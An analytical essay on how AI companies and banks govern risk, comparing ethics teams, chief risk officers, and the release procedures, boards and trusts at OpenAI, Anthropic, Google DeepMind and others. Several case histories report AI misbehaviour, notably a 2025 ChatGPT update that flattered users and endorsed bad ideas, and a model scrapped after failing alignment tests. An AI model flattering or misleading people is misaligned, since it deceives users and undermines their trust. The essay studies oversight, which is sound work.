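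This can happen even when nobody is cynical. Metcalf and colleagues compare technology companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures responsibly, yet had gradually come to treat evidence that something was wrong as acceptable. NASA at least had a clear idea of what loss would be intolerable, which technology companies in 2019 lacked, according to Metcalf and colleagues. Safety frameworks now define such losses for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

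The interview studies suggest some practical signs of a working structure:

- The review begins while the design can still change.
- Reviewers can require a change, or can name an executive who will require it for them.
- Fixes have their own budget, so ethics staff don't have to ask the product team to pay.
- The company counts the work in promotions and performance reviews. Some volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed couldn't work out how to describe theirs in an evaluation.
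- Product staff know the reviewers exist. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.
- Some reviews end in refusal, and the refusal holds.

The last sign is the most telling, although a working review may also have few refusals if product managers fix problems in advance.

A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described something close to a working structure. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any use marked as sensitive in the assessment. They mostly liked the arrangement. Interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists, which can get an expert involved but don't fix problems themselves.

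Rakova and colleagues also report a proposal for a veto from a workshop they held at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted individual employees, internal committees and board members to be able to stop a system, and wanted no other consideration to override that decision. The participants were self-selected and interested in responsible AI, and nobody had tried the idea at a real company, so the proposal shows what practitioners thought they lacked but is not evidence that a veto works.

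### What newer studies add

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this account. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of interviews, surveys and similar studies, found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and that companies had made the work more professional and routine. It also found that practitioners often still lacked the expertise, training and organisational support to do the work well.

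*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) is about product managers, the people ethics staff most often have to persuade. The researchers interviewed 25 people and surveyed more than 300 in product-management roles. Uncertainty and a sense that responsibility was spread too thinly held managers back. Commitment from leaders and clear organisational principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely.

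A practice that 10% of managers follow can't become 14 times as common, so the 14-fold figure either describes a very rare practice or is a ratio of odds. If it is a ratio of odds, a practice could rise from 10% of managers to about 61%, still a large difference. "Up to" also means that the figure is the largest of several effects. Some of the difference may arise because responsible managers are more inclined to notice, or to join, companies whose leaders care. Even so, a survey of this size gives some support to what the earlier interviewees said about leadership.

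The product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" rather than the "gatekeepers" they are usually portrayed as. If ethics staff think the product manager decides, and the product manager thinks someone else does, several sympathetic people can hear a concern without anyone acting on it.

Unresolved concerns seem to be common among developers in general. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo, in which more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer. This regret doesn't show that the developers objected at the time or that their employers overruled them.

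### Risk officers and extreme losses at banks

Banks offer a more rigorous test because their losses are measurable. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, which together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. The paper uses annual reports and regulatory filings to score the strength and independence of each company's risk function for each year from 1994 to 2009. Many of the companies had a chief risk officer, the person responsible for risk across the whole business, but this officer's standing varied widely.

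| Component of the index | How the researchers measured it | Figure across all banks and years |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% |
| Rank | That officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| High pay | That officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Relative pay | The officer's pay without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% on average |
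| Board experience | At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
| Board activity | The risk committee met more often than the average bank's that year | 43.9% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined these measures using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation in several related measures. The method calculates the weights from the data, so the researchers didn't have to decide whether pay matters more than meetings. The weights therefore reflect which features tend to occur together at banks, not how well each feature prevents losses.

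Their main outcome was tail risk, which they measured as the average return on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. The average bank's shares lost 4.7% on such a day.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next, even when the researchers compared each bank with itself at different times. The link depends on adjusting for other differences between banks, such as size. Without those adjustments, the correlation between the index and the following year's tail risk was negative but too weak to distinguish from chance.

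Strong risk officers may make banks safer, or cautious banks may be the ones that hire strong risk officers. Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's own evidence supports the second explanation. Banks that had done badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did, which looks like a lasting difference in culture. But banks whose chief executives gained more from volatile share prices tended to have a higher index, which doesn't fit the idea that only cautious banks invested in control. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes any fixed difference in culture, and further statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole result either. Ellul and Yerramilli still said that the two explanations were very difficult to separate.

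They also considered decoupling, though not by that name. Banks might appoint risk managers to satisfy their supervisors and leave the real power with the traders. If every bank had done so, the index should have been unrelated to losses.

### Risk officers and risky derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that many US banks appointed chief risk officers around 2000, when regulators introduced policies to control banks' risk-taking. The banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then soared. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. The study covered the 157 largest US banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post by Ncontracts, which sells risk-management software.

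The authors proposed two mechanisms. The first is that risk experts arrived aiming to maximise risk-adjusted returns, which means the most profit for the risk taken. If a bank may risk losing up to $100 million and its current positions put $60 million at risk, an officer with this aim sees $40 million of unused allowance, while one who wants to minimise risk is content with the gap. According to the American Sociological Association, which published the study, risk officers came to think that a margin for error didn't serve shareholders, and they promoted derivatives to bring risk up to the permitted limit.

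The second mechanism is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible tend to feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. According to the University of Toronto, appointing a senior risk officer signalled to other managers that someone else was handling risk, so they had less reason to watch their own.

The rise in derivatives could have other explanations. A bank that plans to trade more of them has a good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the plan could have led to both the appointment and the rise. Other people were also involved. An earlier version of the study, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), lists chief executives and fund managers alongside risk officers in its title, and its summary mentions the effects of "other powerful groups".

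### Reconciling the two findings

The simplest difference between the studies is what they measured. Pernell and colleagues measured whether a bank had appointed a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much standing the officer and the board's risk committee had. Only about 40% of the banks in their sample had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so by the time of the crisis having one was no longer enough on its own to distinguish a safe bank from a dangerous one.

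The outcomes differ too, since a bank can use derivatives either to gamble or to insure itself, but this doesn't fully resolve the conflict. In their 2010 draft covering 74 banks, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis and traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets. In their later version, they found that banks with larger derivatives-trading businesses went on to have stronger risk functions. Both findings would make sense if banks build controls because they trade derivatives, and the controls then limit the trading.

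*Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of bank risk functions, found that chief risk officers also differed in how they understood their role as a business partner. Some wanted to be an influential expert voice in important decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. The index doesn't measure what the officer was trying to achieve. A well-paid executive who attends every important meeting could use that standing to restrain traders or to help them.

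A risk function probably needs both standing and a mandate to restrain risk-taking. An officer without standing has little effect on traders and may make other managers complacent. Giving an officer standing and a mandate to use up the margin could do more harm than having one who is ignored. This interpretation goes beyond what either group tested, but it fits both sets of results better than a general claim that risk officers are or aren't effective.

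### How far the comparison carries over to AI companies

AI companies differ from banks in ways that make the statistical results hard to apply to them. Banks had government supervisors even before the crisis, and the Dodd-Frank Act later required a board risk committee at listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets and a chief risk officer at those with at least $50 billion, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. A bank's risk officer can tell a trader that an examiner will ask about a position. The ethics staff in the study by Metcalf and colleagues had no clear outside requirement to cite, and a senior research leader said that people would skip any step they saw as a useless roadblock, "because they don't have to".

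In research on corporate privacy cited by Rakova and colleagues, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that ambiguity about what was required gave privacy professionals more power, because companies relied on their judgement. A vague law with a serious penalty may therefore help a governance team more than a precise one, because the company needs someone to interpret it.

The lack of loss data is a bigger obstacle. Banks have daily share prices, and some of their loans default even in ordinary years. An AI developer may go years without a serious accident because its safety staff are good, because its models aren't yet dangerous enough to cause one, or because it is lucky. There are also far too few frontier developers for a comparison like the one across 72 banks.

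Outsiders could still use the index's criteria to assess an AI company. They could check whether one person is responsible for safety across the whole business, whether that person is an executive, whether anyone on the relevant board committee understands the technology, and how often the committee meets. OpenAI would probably score poorly on rank, because its head of safety is two levels below the chief research officer. Pay would be harder to compare, because the researchers relied on the disclosures listed companies must make about what their five best-paid executives earn. A low score would be a reason for concern, but nobody has shown that these features reduce accidents at AI companies.

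The two mechanisms that Pernell and colleagues propose apply more easily to technology companies, because interviews there contain hints of both. Some product staff told ethics workers that a concern was somebody else's problem. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team, even though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He pointed out that launches already went through review.

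Like the risk officers, the ethics worker who presented herself as someone who could improve the product made her expertise useful to the business. This approach is harmless, and often helpful, when the problem is a model that works badly for some customers. But it doesn't help when the right advice is to leave AI out of the feature altogether, which several people told Ali and colleagues was sometimes the case.

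A safety framework can create the same temptation as a bank's risk limit. If a framework forbids release above a certain level of danger, a risk-evaluation team can treat the gap below that level as a margin for error or as room the company ought to use. A team that encourages the company to use that room may be invited to every launch meeting and have a great deal of influence, while making the company's releases riskier.

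## Who recommends and who decides on a model release

Safety staff at an AI company need standing and a mandate to restrain their colleagues, and the company's written release procedure shows how much of each they have. At the frontier developers, risk-evaluation staff mostly supply evidence for release decisions, and executives make them. The companies differ more in who oversees the executives. OpenAI has a board-level committee that can halt a release, while Anthropic has a trust that can replace most of the board but has no stated power over individual models.

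### OpenAI's advisory group and its chief executive

OpenAI last revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the framework tracks biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two levels of ability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

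OpenAI staff prepare a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the group as an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company that oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI publishes a system card at launch.

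So the group has an advisory role, and Altman can overrule it without breaking OpenAI's rule against deploying a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice, but somebody still has to judge whether a model meets them. For example, if a model's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, the group might think that is too few, while Altman could decide it is enough and release the model.

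The group's members also work for the person they advise, much as Brundage did, but they have the advantage of a fixed place in the procedure, which he lacked. Altman can reject their recommendation, but he can't easily avoid receiving one, and he may later have to explain the rejection to the board.

The assessment of OpenAI's Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows how the first step works. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from expert opinions and several days of new test results that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused some of its work while the assessment continued. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and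 exploit them without a person guiding each step. "Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has reached", and choosing between them required a judgement that could not be read off a test score, so the people who interpret results can matter as much as the people who run the tests.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Much of the document dates from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said the tighter measures were not solely a response to the attack on Hugging Face. The measures required enough computing power to need backing from senior leadership. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The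 rewrite does not seem to have replaced the old text yet. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it designated Astra in September, and Stokel-Walker described the procedure from that version in mid-November.

A second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how OpenAI's practices fit laws in California and the European Union. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, so the newer document doesn't appear to take the release decision away from the chief executive.

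### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, ranks above Altman. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The foundation kept control of the company and a 26% stake in it. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors.

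The memorandum also lets the committee require changes to safety procedures. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can even stop the launch of a model that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. It can therefore disagree with Altman's judgement that a model is within the thresholds, or object to a danger that the framework doesn't cover. OpenAI had already said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch, but that was company policy, which the company could withdraw. The memorandum makes the power part of an agreement with a state official.

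By the definition used here, the committee has a veto, and it is the only body in these procedures with an explicit power to stop a model that has passed every internal test. Its independence is much less clear, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

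Directors also depend on employees to tell them what is happening. If the committee first hears of a disagreement the day before a launch, it has almost no time to examine the evidence before choosing between trusting the executives and stopping a finished product. A dissenting recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group would be the obvious warning, if the committee sees it. Aprill observed that companies have to publish so little about their governance that outsiders can hardly tell how well it works.

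The decision in late September to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates her point. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) described the decision as seemingly made by OpenAI alone and argued that no private company should be making it. The fact that the head of safety gave the explanation is some evidence that her staff's tests mattered, but it doesn't show whether the advisory group recommended the decision or whether Altman needed persuading.

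### Anthropic's reports and its Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 and had amended it three times by the end of May. The main evidence that decision-makers and outsiders receive is now a Risk Report, which the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires every three to six months. The report must cover every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions, alongside a roadmap of safety goals, and still issues a system card for each new model.

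A periodic report is a weaker check on releases than a review tied to each launch. If Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in January and June, a model launched in March falls between them. Anthropic has procedures, which it refined in May, for updating its account of a single model's risks between reports. How well these procedures work probably matters more to any given launch than the main report does.

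The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff compiled a report on the model's abilities, and the chief executive and the officer made the final decision together. They had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* describes much the same process under the policy's 2026 rewrite. The chief executive and the officer give final approval, and the board and the Trust receive the approved reports. This summary is weak evidence because it comes from a partisan site, though it is consistent with the earlier texts.

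On this account, the officer is the closest equivalent to a bank's chief risk officer among the companies discussed here. The officer shares in the decision, whereas OpenAI's advisory group only recommends. If both signatures are necessary, the officer has a veto. How much protection this provides depends on who holds the job. In October 2024, Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder can disagree with the chief executive without fearing for his career, but a chief science officer also wants the company's models to succeed.

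Whoever decides on a release relies on tests that may understate the danger. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its public log of changes to the policy that some of its 2024 tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers give a model several attempts and count the best one. If a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. An executive who saw only the 10% figure would underestimate what a persistent user could do. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

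The judgement has also become harder, and it depends more on who makes it when test results are inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

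### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it concluded early on that this form was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law permits directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone for doing so. The company therefore created a trust with up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, and gave it a special class of shares. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called this arrangement the company's main innovation. The Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

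When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept control of most other votes. Founder LLC holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use that share, and a majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, however many shares the public buys. Anthropic justified this in its filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported.

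None of this settles who makes the final decision on a release, and Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus did not make it clear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions. Directors of a Delaware company have general authority over its business, so Anthropic's board could presumably stop a release. But if nobody has to ask the board to approve important launches, it may learn of a dispute only after the model is on sale.

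The Trust is even further removed from release decisions. It does not manage daily operations and, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a model that Amodei wanted to release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace enough of them and wait for the new ones to act. The model could launch before then. Directors may still take the trustees seriously beforehand because the trustees could replace them.

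Since an amendment in April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. These changes are modest, but they make the trustees less dependent on the executives' own account of the risks.

Critics doubted the Trust's strength well before the share sale. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The prospectus disclosed more of the terms, which support part of the criticism. According to thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can't overrule the Trust alone, but they can if the employees, who work for them, join them. Employees vote on special matters through a separate class of shares, allotted almost entirely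 in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

The people in these posts may matter as much as the rules. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees, and the founders helped choose the first of them. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience running a business whose products regulators can refuse, but neither man comes from AI research. Anthropic has also used an exemption in stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee, so she has a say in nominating people who will oversee her and her brother.

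### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind's procedure relies on a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable given its safeguards. Under the February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a dangerous level of ability could go on general release only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. The framework named several possible bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025, Google extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

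On paper, this gives a committee the power to approve, while OpenAI's committee of insiders can only advise. But the committee may not be independent, since DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council in 2025. The framework also didn't specify which council would rule on a particular model. Unless another rule prevents it, a sponsor who expects trouble from one council has an incentive to send the case to another.

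If Google's transfer of its AI responsibility staff to global affairs means testers receive models later, the councils will approve launches with less information.

The table adds Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The entries for these three and for Google are based on frameworks published in 2025, so current wording may differ. A dash marks an unclear detail.

| Company | Who reviews or recommends | Who decides | Who sits above the decision |
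|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Internal staff, with outside reviewers for some reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, with four of seven directors chosen by the Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A company governance council | — |
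| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Board, through general oversight |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields | A leadership team | — |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | — | — |

Microsoft is unusual in letting the executives who run its AI governance programme decide on releases. A governance team has less persuading to do when its own head gives the approval, though that executive could delegate the decision to someone with other priorities. xAI's framework relied more on numerical limits. For example, a model was supposed to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Executives would find it hard to dispute a fixed limit, but it gives staff no basis for objecting to a dangerous model that scores well.

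### Where each team comes in

Risk-evaluation staff have the clearest role in these procedures because the thresholds apply to what they measure. They act first, and everyone later in the process works from their results. They don't usually make decisions, but if they find that a model has crossed a threshold, someone else must respond.

Governance staff are involved earlier, when the company writes the thresholds, and again when it has to interpret them. Anthropic's rewrite set one threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the overall rate and said that the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but the choice could affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Researchers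 who worked twice as fast would still have to wait for computing power, so overall progress would probably not double. A model could therefore double productivity and remain below the threshold. Whoever settles such a definition can affect several later releases without attending the launch meetings.

Societal-impact staff have almost no formal role in release decisions. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and societal impacts research. The dangers OpenAI tracks do not include effects on jobs or institutions either.

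Societal-impact teams have two possible ways to influence release decisions. Anthropic's Risk Reports have to weigh risks against benefits, and the company's economists are well placed to describe the benefits. This would give them a say, although mostly in providing reasons to release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the mass persuasion that the company had dropped from its critical risks in 2025. Legal requirements have thus given researchers who study a social harm something to cite.

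Anthropic's societal-impact researchers also have an informal route through their boss. Jack Clark, who runs the Anthropic Institute, is one of the seven co-founders, so he has a vote on the founders' 50.1% share and can help choose three directors. However, the published rules give the head of the Institute no power over a launch.

### The November 2023 test at OpenAI

A frontier developer's board has openly used its full power against a chief executive only once, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which had offered them jobs. Investors also pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that he was coming back, and most of the directors who had removed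 him left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Many people had assumed that the directors acted out of fear about AI safety, and Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account and the review's finding can both be true, because a board that doubts what it is told about safety reviews may be unable to oversee releases even if it has no objection to any particular product.

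The episode is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. Employees had a great deal to lose from the sudden removal of their chief executive, but they would lose much less from a two-month delay to one product, and many might agree with it. The committee's present power to halt a release is better suited to such a case because the directors can use it without dismissing anyone. If Altman refused to comply, however, they would have to try to dismiss him, as they did unsuccessfully in 2023, and would again need the staff to accept it.

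Anthropic's directors could end up in a similar position to OpenAI's. The trustees can change the board, and the new board could dismiss Amodei, but the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff successfully did, and they would also have votes.

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, it gave employees very little explanation, and they had no document showing that colleagues they respected shared the board's view. A board that wanted to hold back a model today would be in a stronger position if the company's own safety advisers had recommended the same thing in writing. Advisers can't stop a launch themselves, but their recommendation could help determine whether a decision to stop one would stand.

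## Releases delayed, restricted or pushed through

In most of the known disputes before 2026, the company released the product on schedule despite staff objections. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held models back or limited who could use them. Much of that restraint followed serious security incidents, which gave executives reasons to slow down regardless of what staff advised, so it may not mean that staff who argue for caution gained influence.

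### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, 2022

Before most of today's safety frameworks existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint procedure for reviewing models. Microsoft dates the processes of their Deployment Safety Board to 2021. The companies defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product, and they applied the procedure to GPT-4.

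In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a summary of a New Yorker investigation by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after an OpenAI board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

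It is unclear who at OpenAI gave the advice. Microsoft reportedly didn't tell OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time, so the objection may have come from staff working directly with Microsoft, without reaching those leaders. Microsoft probably went ahead because it wanted to move quickly. Around that time, one of its executives told the Ethics and Society team that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast.

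The joint board failed because Microsoft had a working copy of the model and its own users, so it could go ahead without the board. A review can stop a launch if engineers need its approval to complete the launch, or if ignoring it has serious consequences. Neither seems to have been true here.

Microsoft may also have missed a useful warning. According to Fortune (2023), users in India appear to have encountered the chatbot months before February 2023, when a *New York Times* columnist published a conversation in which it declared its love for him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that researchers, policy experts and engineers studied the technology's possible harms together before the launch, according to Semafor. Either those reviewers knew what had happened in India and failed to prevent similar behaviour, or the company had taken the risk of an unreviewed test without telling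 them what it learned.

### GPT-4o and its fallback plan, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported complaints from employees that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was about five months old at launch, so this release was an early trial of whether the framework's tests could delay a popular product.

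In the account carried by Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative who took part in the preparations said he had realised that the timing would be tight and had spoken to Mira Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the Preparedness team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group what was coming. He said the team had the full support of top executives.

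Executives can accept a worrying result much more easily when they have a fallback plan, because they can release the older version instead of cancelling an event that customers and journalists are expecting. The Preparedness team could therefore have changed what OpenAI released without moving the date. A team that can't win an argument about a date may do better to ask for a similar fallback.

However, the plan did not address dangers that a rushed test would miss. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that staff had worked extremely long days testing GPT-4o, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's assessment, published that August, had rated the model's persuasiveness as medium risk, a level at which the framework permitted release. A slower test might therefore have produced a more accurate report without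 changing the decision to launch.

The representative's account is self-interested, and the employees who complained aren't neutral either, but the two sides don't contradict each other on the main facts. The team said beforehand that time was short, and leadership responded with money and a fallback instead of more time. The team therefore had some influence over how OpenAI ran the launch, but none over its timing.

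### A flattering ChatGPT and a restricted Grok, 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, agreed with bad ideas, and encouraged people's anger or doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published an account of the decision in early May. Its automated tests had looked good, as had its A/B tests, which compare how small groups of users react to the old and new versions. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no figures to support their impression. It launched because of the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

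Ali and colleagues interviewed ethics staff who had faced a similar problem, because product teams wanted objections in the form of numbers. In OpenAI's case, the numbers also measured the wrong thing. People enjoy flattery, at least for a few days, so a model can do well in an A/B test because it flatters them. The new version's training had also given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had probably weakened the signals that held sycophancy in check.

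The testers were overruled, but their concerns may have led to a better procedure. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. A tester with similarly vague concerns in 2026 should therefore have been able to cite a rule. OpenAI made these promises only after a public embarrassment, and it is hard to separate the testers' influence on them from that of the millions of users who had seen the results.

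Harikrishnan A (2025) reported in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* that Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 on its Azure cloud service only as a limited preview in August 2025, and attributed this to safety concerns after earlier controversies over Grok. This was a change of pace, because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had moved quickly to add new models to the same service earlier in the year. It is unclear which staff asked for the limited preview. Microsoft also had little to lose by restricting Grok 4, since it sold many other models, and it could expect some of the blame if Grok 4 caused harm.

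### Adult mode and advertising in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults starting that December. OpenAI later moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. The plan, known as adult mode, drew objections from inside the company and from experts OpenAI had appointed to advise it.

OpenAI's vice president for product policy led a governance team that wrote rules for using the company's products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues she opposed adult mode. She doubted that OpenAI could keep teenagers away from the material and thought its protections against child sexual exploitation content were too weak. OpenAI had dismissed her in January, saying that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied. The company also said that her departure was unrelated to any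 concern she had raised. The newsletter Memorandum counted the dismissal among signs that disagreements at AI companies were becoming more public.

The outside advisers belonged to a council on well-being that OpenAI had set up in October 2025. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they unanimously opposed the plan at a January meeting. They worried about emotional dependence on the chatbot as well as about children. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, an error that would let those minors use the feature.

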